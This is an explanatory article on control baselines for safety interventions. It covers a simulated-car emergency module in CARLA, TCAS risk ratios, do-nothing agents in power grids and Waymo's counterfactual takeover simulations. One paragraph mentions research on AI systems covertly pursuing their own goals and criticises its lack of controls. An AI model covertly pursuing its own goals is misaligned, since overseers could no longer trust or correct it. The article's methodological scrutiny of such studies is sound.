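# Baselines for judging safety interventions: no-action controls, random-action controls and what success rates against them show

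## An emergency response tested in a simulator, and the questions its success rate raises

A safety intervention temporarily takes over or blocks a system's actions to prevent harm. The system may be a self-driving car, a factory robot or a software agent that runs on a language model. It normally chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. A separate module monitors the situation and overrides the policy when danger appears, for example by braking the car or halting the robot's arm before its next movement.

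Engineers test such modules by staging an emergency many times and counting how often it ends well. Each staging under one set of conditions is a run, or repetition, and the success rate is the share of runs in which the defined harm did not occur. This rate alone doesn't show how much harm the intervention prevented. An intervention with a success rate of 71% may have prevented harm in 71 of every 100 runs, but most of those runs might have ended well without it, or braking hard might have prevented more harm. To find out, engineers need controls, which are further runs with no intervention or with something cruder in its place. The success rates of these controls are the baselines for judging the intervention.

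Drug trials follow the same logic. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a control group lets researchers separate the outcomes that a treatment causes from outcomes with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease. The treated group and the control group should therefore match in everything that could influence the outcome, except the treatment. Patients differ, so trials approximate this match by assigning them to groups at random. Matching is much easier in a simulator, where an experimenter can put the same car on the same road in front of the same obstacle as often as necessary and change only the intervention.

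Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021), in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, did roughly this with a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their experiment is early and modest. Driving systems have improved a lot since, and the team said they were not trying to build the best obstacle avoidance for a car. But the experiment is small enough to describe in full, and it includes several of the comparisons needed to interpret a success rate.

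A policy learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward, performs well in situations like those it was trained in. In a very different situation its choices become unreliable. Retraining takes time and repeated encounters with the new danger, so the system needs another way to respond at the first encounter. Other researchers had already used a measure of unfamiliarity to detect such situations. Maguire and colleagues proposed using the same measure to escape them, by choosing whatever actions make the surroundings look familiar again. They give the example of an aircraft that sinks so close to the ground that disturbed air makes it hard to control. Climbing returns it to conditions it was designed for.

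### The trigger: an image that the network cannot rebuild

The module uses an autoencoder to measure unfamiliarity. This neural network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. It rebuilds images well if they resemble its training images and badly if they do not. Maguire and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which draws the list from a probability distribution. They trained it on 72,000 camera images of 64 by 64 pixels, collected while CARLA's autopilot drove around a simulated town without obstacles for one hour of simulated time.

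During a test run, the module computes the reconstruction error of every new camera image:

*e* = (1/*P*) Σ (*I*ₖ − *Ĩ*ₖ)²

*I*ₖ is the intensity of the *k*-th value in the camera image, *Ĩ*ₖ is the corresponding value in the rebuilt image, and *P* is the number of values, which is 12,288 for an image of this size with three colour channels. On an empty street, the error stays within a narrow band. When a vending machine stands in the lane, the error rises as the machine fills more of the picture.

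The module forecasts the error, because waiting for it to cross a limit would lose distance that the car needs. At each time step, the module fits a second-degree polynomial to the last 15 errors, which cover three quarters of a second, and extends the curve seven steps ahead. The takeover starts if the last three of those seven forecasts are above a threshold. Requiring three forecasts instead of one makes a false alarm from a single noisy value less likely.

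Maguire and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each scenario, ranging from 29 to 38, after looking at the errors that were normal for it before deployment. For one scenario, they also fitted a probability distribution to the normal errors on that road and took the limit below which 99.5% of them should fall. This more principled method gave 35.65, close to the 35 they had chosen by hand. Both methods relied on normal errors measured before the emergency. A car on the open road would need one threshold that works everywhere, or a rule for changing it from street to street.

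### The response: thirty steps of trial and error

Once the takeover starts, the module replaces the policy's actions for 30 time steps, which is 1.5 seconds of simulated time at 20 frames a second. Each action is two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the pedals and one for steering. For the pedals, 0 is full braking, 0.5 is neither pedal and 1 is full throttle. For steering, 0 is full left, 0.5 is straight ahead and 1 is full right. The module has no model of how the car moves and no information about what the obstacle is, so it has to find, while the car rolls towards the obstacle, which combinations of pedal and steering make the picture less strange.

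The module is designed to minimise the rate at which the reconstruction error changes, rather than the error itself. In some emergencies no manoeuvre can reduce the error, because the car is too close to swerve and the obstacle keeps growing in the picture until the car stops. Braking still slows the rise in error, so minimising the rate of increase can lead the module to brake. When swerving would make the error fall, the same objective favours swerving.

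The search itself uses Bayesian optimisation, a family of techniques for finding good settings when every trial is costly. One time step goes as follows:

1. The module computes the error of the newest image, smooths the series of errors and subtracts the previous smoothed value from the latest one. It records the difference as the result of the action it has just taken.
2. It penalises older results, since an action that worked eight metres from the obstacle may not work at three. The penalty is 6.15 ln *τ* + 0.1, where *τ* is the age of the result in time steps.
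3. It fits a Gaussian process to the penalised results. This is a statistical model that predicts the error rate of an untried action from the results of similar actions, and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
4. It scores the possible actions by *μ*(*a*) + √(*β* · *σ*²(*a*)) and takes the one with the best score. *μ*(*a*) is the predicted merit of action *a*, which for this purpose means a low error rate, and *σ*²(*a*) is the uncertainty of that prediction.

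The factor *β* controls how much the module experiments by giving a bonus to actions with uncertain results. It starts at 0.07 and reaches zero by the fifth step, so the bonus lasts for the first quarter of a second. After that, the module chooses the action the model predicts to be best.

At the first step the model contains no data and all actions score the same, so the first action is in effect a guess. The method can therefore beat random actions only through what it learns from the few frames that follow.

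The module works on pixel errors and uses no information about collisions. The experimenters count crashes, so the success rate tests the idea that familiar means safe. The error can fall without the car becoming safer. Maguire and colleagues observed that the error dropped sharply when the car turned towards the neighbouring lane, because the obstacle then left the camera's view. With a forward-facing camera and a stationary obstacle, turning the view away from the obstacle is much the same as steering away from it. That might not hold if a second car were approaching from the side.

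### Trigger and response as separate parts

An intervention consists of a trigger, the event or decision that starts it, and a response, the series of actions that follows. Either can fail independently. A perfect manoeuvre does no good if it begins two metres from the obstacle, and neither does an early alarm if the module has nothing useful to do next. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found the second problem in much of the work on detecting unfamiliar situations, which leaves a robot with a measure of its uncertainty but no suitable action.

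Robotics researchers mostly call such modules safety filters, but they divide them into parts in slightly different ways. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a monitor that evaluates proposed commands from a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes three components: a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and an intervention mechanism that determines when and how the fallback applies. The trigger consists of the monitor and the rule for when the fallback applies, while the response consists of the fallback policy and how it is applied.

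The distinction between the two is not always clear. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) tested a filter on a simulated racing car. At every time step, the filter considers the actions that keep the car's clearance from shrinking too fast and applies the one closest to the policy's choice. Such a filter may correct the steering slightly in one frame and override it completely in the next, so it has no single moment of takeover. Like the CARLA experiment five years earlier, the system uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but for a different purpose. A high error signals that the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, and the filter becomes more cautious.

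Other recent systems have replaced both parts. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system whose tests include a CARLA-based benchmark, the trigger is a set of explicit rules. If they reject every path that the driving policy proposes, a recovery planner takes over. A model that processes images and text then picks a manoeuvre, such as braking, passing the obstacle or reversing, and the same rules check the resulting path before the car follows it. Seo and colleagues stayed closer to the 2021 idea, using the uncertainty of a learned model of the world as a stand-in for dangers missing from its training data. But they prepared the response in advance, by computing a fallback policy that steers away from both known failures and highly uncertain situations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), another survey, covers methods in which large pretrained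 models generate a fallback on the spot.

*A-EMS* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2022), a direct successor to the 2021 method, presented the same approach at a robotics conference. Its responses draw on 30 to 80 data points, while the original needed about 30.

A single success rate for a whole intervention combines the quality of the trigger with that of the response. The CARLA experiment has two test series, one of which removes the trigger as a factor.

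### Nine obstacles, two speeds

Maguire and colleagues set up nine scenarios at five places in the simulated town, each with a stationary obstacle blocking the car's path. The obstacle is another car in four scenarios and a different object in each of the other five: a garbage container, a motorcycle, a vending machine, a cash machine and a street sign. The autoencoder was trained on images of the same town, so only the obstacles were new to it.

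CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the car, although the paper's argument concerns learned policies. The experimenters had switched off the autopilot's collision detection and avoidance, so it followed the road as though the obstacle were not there. They described this as a worst case, in which avoiding the collision depends entirely on the intervention.

The simulator test compared three conditions. In the first, the module chose the response by Bayesian optimisation. The random-action control also took over from the autopilot, but drew pedal and steering values at random at each time step. In the no-action control, the autopilot kept driving.

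The 20 km/h series tested the complete module, including the detector, with 20 runs per method in each scenario. On average, the detector raised the alarm about eight metres from the obstacle. A car that neither brakes nor turns covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, or 29 frames, so the 30-step response had to avoid the obstacle in roughly the time it takes to run. Maguire and colleagues attribute some of the collisions to the late alarm. In those runs the manoeuvre was sensible and nearly succeeded, and an earlier alarm might have prevented the collision.

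In the series at 30 km/h, they left out the detector and started the response by hand, at the same location for the module and the random actions. With this fixed trigger, both methods began at the same distance from the obstacle and at the same speed. The number of runs per method ranged from 20 in most scenarios to 100 in the first.

### What happened in the runs

The table shows the share of runs in which the car avoided a collision. Each figure at 20 km/h comes from 20 runs, and the last column gives the number of runs per method at 30 km/h. With no action, the success rate was 0% in all nine scenarios at both speeds.

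| Scenario | Obstacle | Module, 20 km/h | Random, 20 km/h | Module, 30 km/h | Random, 30 km/h | Runs at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green car | 80% | 10% | 82% | 5% | 100 |
| 2 | Garbage container | 65% | 20% | 90% | 25% | 20 |
| 3 | Motorcycle | 75% | 35% | 75% | 10% | 20 |
| 4 | Red car | 75% | 50% | 80% | 25% | 20 |
| 5 | Vending machine | 75% | 25% | 85% | 70% | 20 |
| 6 | Blue car | 45% | 5% | 55% | 40% | 20 |
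| 7 | Cash machine | 75% | 30% | 70% | 25% | 20 |
| 8 | Orange car | 70% | 25% | 25% | 7.5% | 40 |
| 9 | Street sign | 80% | 15% | 57.5% | 17.5% | 40 |
| Average | | 71% | 24% | 68.8% | 25% | |

The module did better than random actions in every scenario at both speeds. The figures for 20 km/h convert to 128 successes in 180 runs for the module and 43 in 180 for random actions. At 30 km/h, they convert to 206 and 54 successes in 300 runs each. The averages in the table weight every scenario equally, however many runs it had. This makes almost no difference for the module, but the average for random actions at 30 km/h is 25%, while only 18% of all runs succeeded. The average is higher because a third of the runs took place in scenario 1, where random actions almost always failed.

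The success rates behind the averages also vary widely. At 30 km/h the module avoided the garbage container in nine runs out of ten and the orange car in one out of four. Maguire and colleagues attribute the weaker results in scenarios 6 to 9 to the curved road, where a car that swerves towards the inside of the bend has to steer much harder than one that leaves the curve on the outside. The method doesn't take into account which side is easier. Obstacle size matters too. The blue car and the cash machine stood at the same place, as did the orange car and the street sign, and at both speeds the module did better against the smaller object in each pair.

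Random actions avoided the vending machine in 5 of 20 runs at 20 km/h and in 14 of 20 at 30 km/h, which is odd because it should be harder to avoid a collision at higher speed. One possible reason is that the response began farther from the machine when it was started by hand than when the detector started it. The module's advantage over random actions in this scenario shrank from 50 percentage points at the lower speed to 15 at the higher one.

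The two series differ in speed, in how the response was started and possibly in starting distance, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of speed. The module's similar averages at 20 and 30 km/h, 71% and 68.8%, therefore do not show that it performs equally well at both speeds. Only comparisons between the module and its controls within the same series are sound.

For scenario 1, Maguire and colleagues also plotted the reconstruction error over the course of the response. When the module controlled the car, it combined braking and turning, and the error rose more slowly and levelled off at a lower value than under random actions or no action. The module therefore achieved what it was optimising for, at least in this scenario, and its high success rate there is consistent with the proposed link between familiarity and safety. This does not establish the link on its own, because braking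 in front of an obstacle would slow the rise of the error and prevent the collision even if familiarity were unrelated to safety in general.

### Five other explanations of a high success rate

Maguire and colleagues concluded that the module selects effective actions, "beyond simply what random chance would allow". Their comparison with random actions supports that conclusion, but showing that the intervention caused its 71% success rate would also require ruling out more mundane explanations.

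A whole field can go wrong when researchers don't test ordinary explanations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers collected striking examples of what the animals had signed but did not ask how often such combinations would occur by chance. Nobody had ruled out that the apes were signing more or less at random until they got a treat. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted the exchanges between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same weakness in research on whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals, where many studies have no control condition or one that doesn't rule out an ordinary explanation.

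For a safety intervention, there are five ordinary explanations to exclude, and each has its own comparison.

An intervention's success rate may include runs that would have ended safely without it. Runs with no action test this, as an untreated group does in a drug trial. In CARLA, every run with no action ended in a collision, though the experimenters had arranged for that by switching off the autopilot's own collision avoidance. In other tests, the success rate with no action is often above zero. The racing policy that Borquez and Fisac tested completed 15 of 60 laps without any filter, on a track with the grip that the filter assumed. With a filter it completed all 60, so at most 45 of those laps can be credited to the filter.

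Perhaps any disturbance would have helped, since almost any change of speed or direction could take a car past an obstacle straight ahead. Runs with random actions test this explanation. Like a placebo, they keep the takeover but remove the ingredient under examination, which here is the choice of actions. Random steering isn't inert as a placebo is, though, and it rescued the simulated car in about a quarter of the runs at 20 km/h. In that series, the module's choice of actions raised the success rate by an average of 47 percentage points over random actions.

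A simple rule, such as full braking, might avoid the parked car just as well as thirty rounds of Bayesian optimisation. Experimenters can test this by comparing the optimisation with a fixed rule, which they set before the test and apply in every run. This is like testing a new drug against an established one instead of against no treatment. Maguire and colleagues remark that "some situations may simply call for maximum braking", but their experiment has no condition in which the car just brakes.

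An intervention can also do better than another because it starts earlier. A car at 20 km/h travels nearly three metres in half a second, and with that extra room a mediocre manoeuvre may beat a good one. To compare responses, an experimenter has to start them at the same moment and in the same state. In the CARLA series at 30 km/h, this was done by hand. In the series at 20 km/h, the detector triggered the response, so the distance to the obstacle could vary from run to run.

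Chance can still affect the success rate. Repeating the runs reduces its effect, and the number of repetitions limits how small a difference an experiment can detect. With 20 runs, one collision more or fewer shifts the success rate by five percentage points. Experimenters can also spread their runs over more situations. *AutoAgent0* averages most of its driving results over only three matched repetitions, but one of its evaluations covers 160 routes. The CARLA experiment concentrated its runs on nine scenarios, and in some of them the module did only slightly better than random actions. Against the vending machine at 30 km/h, the module succeeded in 17 of 20 runs (85%) and random actions in 14 (70%). Only a statistical test can determine how often chance alone would produce a gap of three runs.

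## The no-action control: how much harm there was to prevent

The amount of harm in the no-action control limits how much an intervention can prevent. If 40 of 100 runs end in a collision without the intervention, it can prevent at most 40 collisions. A success rate of 71% would be 11 percentage points above the control's 60%.

In the CARLA experiment, all of the module's 71% counts as improvement only because the autopilot's own collision avoidance was switched off. The no-action runs show that the obstacle blocked the way, but not how often a car with working collision avoidance would have hit it. Such a car would probably have stopped in front of some of the nine obstacles without the module.

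When the no-action success rate is 0%, experimenters also cannot tell whether the intervention causes collisions, because every run would end in one anyway. To find out, they need runs in which the car would get through safely without intervention, for example with the vending machine on the pavement instead of in the lane.

### Four meanings of "no action"

In the CARLA experiment, "no action" meant that the autopilot carried on driving. The term can also mean other conditions, and the choice can change the result. Suppose an obstacle stands just beyond the start of a bend. If the autopilot carries on, the car follows the bend and hits the obstacle. An experimenter could instead hold the last command, keeping the pedals and steering wheel where they were before the bend. The car then drives straight off the road and may miss the obstacle. A null command, with neither pedal pressed and the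 wheels straight, has much the same effect, except that the car also slows down. If the car misses the obstacle, a count of collisions with it would record either run as a success, even though the car left the road.

For an add-on safety module, the right control is normally to let the policy carry on, since that is what would happen without the module. Holding the last command makes sense if the machine would actually do that, for example if a robot's controller repeats its last instruction until a new one arrives.

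It is also possible to remove the whole agent. For a car this makes little sense, because a car that isn't there cannot crash. For an AI agent that people could decide not to deploy, it is a natural comparison, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, made it their reference point. They wanted to separate agents that merely do less well than possible from agents that do damage. Their baseline value is the value that people can expect if nobody deploys the agent:

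*V*∅ = E[ Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*S*ₜ₊₁) ]

*S*ₜ₊₁ is the state of the world after *t* + 1 time steps without the agent, *r* is the value that people place on that state, and *γ* is a discount factor below 1 that gives later states less weight. The sum covers all time steps from *t* = 0, and E is the average over everything uncertain. An agent that achieves a lower total than this has made things worse.

The world keeps changing in this baseline. In a toy example, its state is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, and positions near one particular square are the most valuable. People have already moved the position close to that square and, without the agent, keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the position people had reached at the start and 3.7 from the progress they make afterwards. An agent that does nothing can be much worse than no agent. In this example the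 agent takes over the moves, so if it always stayed put, it would achieve only the 4.1.

Marklund and colleagues also consider the value of acting at random, a common reference point in reinforcement learning. In 2015, for example, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues rated their game-playing agent on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for human performance. Marklund and colleagues reject the value of acting at random as a substitute for the baseline value because its meaning depends on the environment. In the building game Minecraft, an agent that acts at random has hardly any effect, so the value is only slightly below the baseline value. Where random actions can destroy a lot, it is far below. In the CARLA experiment, random actions did better than no action, so their value was above the baseline value.

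### The risk ratio in aircraft collision avoidance

Since the 1980s, aviation engineers have compared encounters between aircraft with and without a safety system. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is compulsory on large passenger aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or keep to a certain vertical speed. Pilots call this instruction a resolution advisory.

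Collisions between airliners are too rare to serve as a measure. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate for jet transport aircraft at about one in 650 million flight hours. Engineers therefore count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

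Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, tested a new version of TCAS for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They drew 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of how pairs of aircraft move when they come close to each other. Colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted this model to nine months of radar data covering more than 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. Espindle's team simulated each encounter repeatedly, changing the equipment on board. In the standard case, a pilot reacts to an advisory after five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

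Without TCAS, about 0.3% of the encounters ended in a near mid-air collision, which is a success rate of 99.7% for doing nothing. If both aircraft had the new version and both pilots responded, the success rate was 99.995%. An improvement of 0.3 percentage points looks negligible, although nearly all the near collisions have disappeared. The risk ratio expresses this better:

risk ratio = *P*(near collision | encounter, with the system) / *P*(near collision | encounter, without the system)

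A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference overall, and a ratio above 1 means it does more harm than good. Version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 0.0159 (1.59%), so it removed 98.41% of the near collisions in the simulated airspace.

An ordinary random sample of encounters would contain few near collisions, and the estimate would be imprecise. Engineers therefore sample dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and correct for this with weights. In the version of the formula that Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, use, each encounter *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ:

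risk ratio = Σ *w*ᵢ *P*ᵢ(near collision, with the system) / Σ *w*ᵢ *P*ᵢ(near collision, without the system)

Each encounter contributes a probability instead of a plain yes or no, because altimeters are slightly inaccurate and the true vertical distance is uncertain.

### Unresolved and induced harm

A risk ratio compares total harm with and without the system, so it doesn't show whether the harm that remains would have happened without it. To find out, engineers have to run each encounter both ways and compare the two outcomes. The following invented example has 10,000 such pairs.

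| | Near collision without the system | No near collision without the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near collision with the system | 5 (unresolved) | 15 (induced) | 20 |
| No near collision with the system | 95 (prevented) | 9,885 (safe either way) | 9,980 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The risk ratio is 20/100, or 0.20, the sum of an unresolved part (5/100) and an induced part (15/100). The system prevents 95 of the 100 original near collisions and creates 15 new ones. A system that prevented only 80 and created none would have the same risk ratio but need a different repair. It would have to act earlier or more forcefully, whereas the first system has to stop steering aircraft into danger. In the 15 induced cases, the first system also endangers people who would have been safe without it.

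The two runs in a pair must share all their random events. If the wind or the other pilot's behaviour differs between them, some pairs will by chance end badly only in the run with the system, and engineers will mistake these for harm the system caused.

Espindle and colleagues divided their results this way. The table shows their figures for version 7.1, converted to near collisions per million encounters and rounded. Where TCAS is present, both aircraft carry it.

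| Condition | Unresolved | Induced | Total | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No TCAS | | | 3,100 | |
| Both pilots respond | 40 | 10 | 49 | 1.59% |
| One pilot ignores the advisories | 166 | 132 | 298 | 9.61% |

If one pilot ignores the advisories, TCAS still cuts near collisions by 90%, but 44% of those that remain would not have happened without it. The two TCAS units coordinate their advisories so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If one pilot does something else, the other pilot's manoeuvre can lead into the first aircraft's path.

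In 2002 an airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed air traffic control instructions that contradicted TCAS. TCAS could reverse an advisory, for example from climb to descend, but it failed to do so. Espindle and colleagues note that a reversal might have prompted the crews to avoid the accident. Version 7.1 was partly a response to such cases. For encounters in which one pilot ignores the advisories, nearly all the improvement came from reducing the harm that TCAS itself caused. The induced part of the risk ratio fell from 4.49% to 4.27%, while the unresolved part fell only from 5.36% to 5.34%.

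The upgrade could also have caused near collisions in encounters that the old version handled well. Espindle and colleagues checked this by pairing encounters in the same way, but with the old version in place of the no-action control. With one unresponsive pilot, 187 near collisions per billion flight hours occurred only under the old version and 6.3 only under the new one.

### Targets, and what the ratio leaves out

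The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, requires a system equivalent to TCAS to have a risk ratio of at most 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system and at most 0.04 when it has one, according to Katz and colleagues. TCAS version 7.1 met both limits in the American simulation, with ratios of 0.123 and 0.016.

Katz and colleagues used these targets to test an experimental system for helicopters and air taxis, which may have to stay in narrow corridors. The system changed only the aircraft's speed, not its path. It reduced near collisions, so it would have looked worthwhile if compared only with no action. But it missed both targets, and in one large set of encounters between cruising aircraft its risk ratios were 6 to 69 times those of systems that turn, climb or descend. If two aircraft fly head-on at the same height, slowing down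 only delays the collision.

This experiment belongs to work on ACAS X, a newer family of systems that replaces the hand-written rules of TCAS with a table of costs. Engineers compute these costs in advance for every combination of situation and advisory, including "no advisory". The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues describes a region of the table in which a collision is imminent but "no advisory" is the best choice, because it is too late for a climb or descent to prevent the collision. The harm measured in the no-action control includes such encounters, although no system can resolve them at that point.

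The risk ratio also depends on the mix of encounters. Espindle and colleagues compared their results for TCAS version 7.0 with earlier ones for the same version from a European encounter model. Against an aircraft without TCAS, the risk ratio was 12.46% in the American encounters and 23.1% in the European ones, so it was below 18% in one simulation and above it in the other. One reason is that 60% to 75% of the aircraft in the American encounters flew level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones, and TCAS has more trouble predicting the height of an aircraft that is climbing or descending.

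Even so, Europe had fewer near collisions per flight hour. Aircraft had an encounter every 61 flight hours in the American data and every 432 in the European data. Combining these rates with the risk without TCAS and the risk ratio gives about eight near collisions per ten million flight hours in the United States and between one and two in Europe, if all aircraft have version 7.0 and all pilots respond. The risk ratio measures how much the system helps in an encounter, but the remaining harm also depends on how often encounters happen and how dangerous they are without the system.

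The "without the system" case can still include some avoidance. The radar tracks behind the American model already reflect the work of air traffic controllers. For drones, *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023) goes further and simulates pilots who look out for each other and steer clear. Underhill and colleagues proposed this as the baseline for a drone's automatic avoidance system, because a drone should be no more dangerous to meet than another piloted aircraft. Suppose 100 encounters end in near collisions if nobody reacts, 50 if pilots keep a lookout, and 10 with the automatic system. The system's risk ratio is then 0.1 against passive aircraft and 0.2 against attentive pilots. The simulated pilots have perfect knowledge of the other aircraft's position and speed, which real pilots have to judge by eye.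 Underhill and colleagues accepted this assumption, which overstates how well pilots avoid each other, because a stronger baseline leads to stricter requirements for drones.

### Power grids, where doing nothing often works

Doing nothing is a strong baseline in power-grid control. Each line in a grid overheats above a certain current. An overloaded line eventually disconnects, its current shifts to the remaining lines, and the failure may cascade into a blackout. Operators can relieve a line cheaply by changing the connections inside a substation, which reroutes the current. In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, for AI agents that make such changes in a simulator.

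The competition's scoring system sets zero at the performance of the do-nothing agent, which changes no connections (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). An immediate blackout scores −100, getting through the scenario safely scores 80, and a perfect agent that also minimises energy losses scores 100.

The do-nothing agent often succeeds, even when it scores zero. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) tested it on a small simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The paper counted the days on which the grid kept supplying its consumers until midnight, both with all lines in service and with an opponent that switched off a random line for four hours twice a day.

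| Agent | Days completed, all lines in service | Days completed, random outages |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 59.80% | 46.57% |
| Greedy | 99.73% | 81.79% |
| N-1 | 100% | 92.39% |

The greedy agent also does nothing until a line reaches 97% of its limit. It then simulates every available action and chooses the one that keeps the load on the most heavily loaded line lowest. The N-1 agent is named after an engineering rule that a grid should survive the loss of any single line. For each action, it also simulates the failure of individual lines and prefers connections that would withstand those failures. During an outage, the greedy agent takes over.

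With all lines in service, doing nothing succeeds on about 60% of days and the greedy agent succeeds on 99.73%. The agent therefore cuts the share of failed days from 40.2% to 0.27%, a risk ratio of less than 0.01. (The comparison is slightly inexact because the do-nothing figure comes from a test set and the greedy agent's from all the days.) With random outages, the greedy agent's success rate is 18 points lower, but its risk ratio is many times larger, at 0.34. The N-1 agent's risk ratio with random outages is 0.14.

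The do-nothing agent's 59.8% success rate depends partly on the length of a run. van der Sar and colleagues used a similar grid but let each run last about four weeks. The do-nothing agent completed none of these runs and kept the grid going for an average of 20.9% of the time, or just under six days. The greedy agent completed all of them. The do-nothing result fits the daily figures reasonably well, although the two grids were not identical. If each day independently had a 59.8% chance of ending well, 28 good days in a row would occur less than once in a million attempts. An experimenter can therefore lower the no-action success rate from 60% to almost zero by making the runs longer.

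When van der Sar and colleagues added an opponent that attacks lines, neither the greedy agent nor the do-nothing agent completed a run. The greedy agent still kept the grid running for 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% for doing nothing. Counting only completed runs would have missed this difference.

The score for doing nothing can also vary between datasets. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) reports scores on data from two of the competitions, and doing nothing scored 0 on one and 50.09 on the other. On the latter, a simple expert rule scored 50.1 and one of the learned agents 51.1. Both results are almost the same as leaving the grid alone, but they would look like half marks if the do-nothing score were not reported. The paper's own agent scored 96.4.

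There is much less evidence on random switching. *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018) describes two random agents for an early version of the simulator. One disconnects a random line at each time step and reconnects the previous one. The other rearranges a random substation at each step and leaves its earlier changes in place. Lerousseau was still collecting benchmarks and gives no scores for either agent. Chauhan and colleagues warn that random actions may black out a grid within a few steps, but their comparison of agents doesn't include a random one.

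The warning is plausible, because a grid with a line missing has less capacity, and a random rearrangement would relieve the line that needs it only by chance. If the warning is right, random actions are worse than no action in a grid, although they were better than no action for the simulated car. An agent that beats random switching could then still cause more blackouts than it prevents, and only a comparison with the do-nothing agent would show this.

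### Human takeovers and what would have happened without them

Test drivers in self-driving cars intervene by taking over when they dislike what the car is doing, and nearly always nothing bad happens afterwards. To know whether a takeover prevented harm, engineers need to see the same situation without it, but exactly the same situation never happens twice on the road.

The self-driving company Waymo has used simulation to fill the gap. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and another 65,000 miles without one. For each takeover, they reconstructed what the car would have done:

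1. They gave the driving software the car's position and motion just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on in simulation. They used the software version that had been in the car, since later versions had already benefited from the lessons of these takeovers.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users.
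3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with the prediction of a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated how severe the impact would have been.

The third step is necessary because other people would have reacted to the car. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows down for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. In the simulation without the takeover, the car keeps slowing, and the car behind drives through it because it follows its recorded path, though a real driver would probably have braked.

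In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation produced no contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, in addition to the 18 that really happened. Five of the eight most serious events, those in which an airbag would have opened, were simulated. The number of real collisions understates how many the software would have had without its operators, and the number of takeovers overstates that figure by far more.

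These estimates depend on how the simulation models other people's behaviour. Most takeovers look unnecessary if the simulated drivers brake promptly, and fewer do if they brake slowly. Waymo's model produced a single reaction to each situation, although real reaction times vary between drivers and from moment to moment. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", and simulated only the few seconds after a takeover, when there is less to guess.

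### Recorded, altered and generated cases

Engineers who assess a driving system before its release also need situations to run without it. They can replay recorded situations, such as reconstructed accidents. They can also alter recorded situations, as Waymo did from the moment of each takeover, or generate new ones from a statistical model, as in the TCAS tests.

Reconstructed accidents have the same limitation as the CARLA scenarios. All of them end in harm without the system, so they can show how many accidents it would have prevented but not how many it would have caused. Generated cases can include the uneventful ones, which are the majority and in which an unnecessary manoeuvre might do damage. However, they are limited to what the statistical model contains. The American encounter model, for instance, only generates encounters between two aircraft, with no third aircraft nearby.

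Because of this gap, Espindle and colleagues also replayed recorded encounters from the busy airspace around Boston, to see whether an aircraft following the new advisories might get in the way of a third aircraft. They started from 518 encounters, but could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded advisory sequences in simulation. The recordings are also a flawed no-action baseline, because TCAS was already active and pilots were responding to its advisories. Once a safety system is in general use, recorded traffic no longer shows what would happen without it, so engineers have to reconstruct that danger with a model.

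## The random-action control: whether the choice of action mattered

In staged emergencies like those in the CARLA experiment, doing nothing always ends in a collision, so almost any braking or swerving can help. An intervention may therefore beat no action simply by changing the car's motion, even if its method of choosing actions contributes nothing.

The success rate of random actions measures how often disturbing the car is enough on its own. If the tested method succeeds more often, the difference comes from its choice of actions. This reasoning holds only if the random actions disturb the car about as much as the tested method does.

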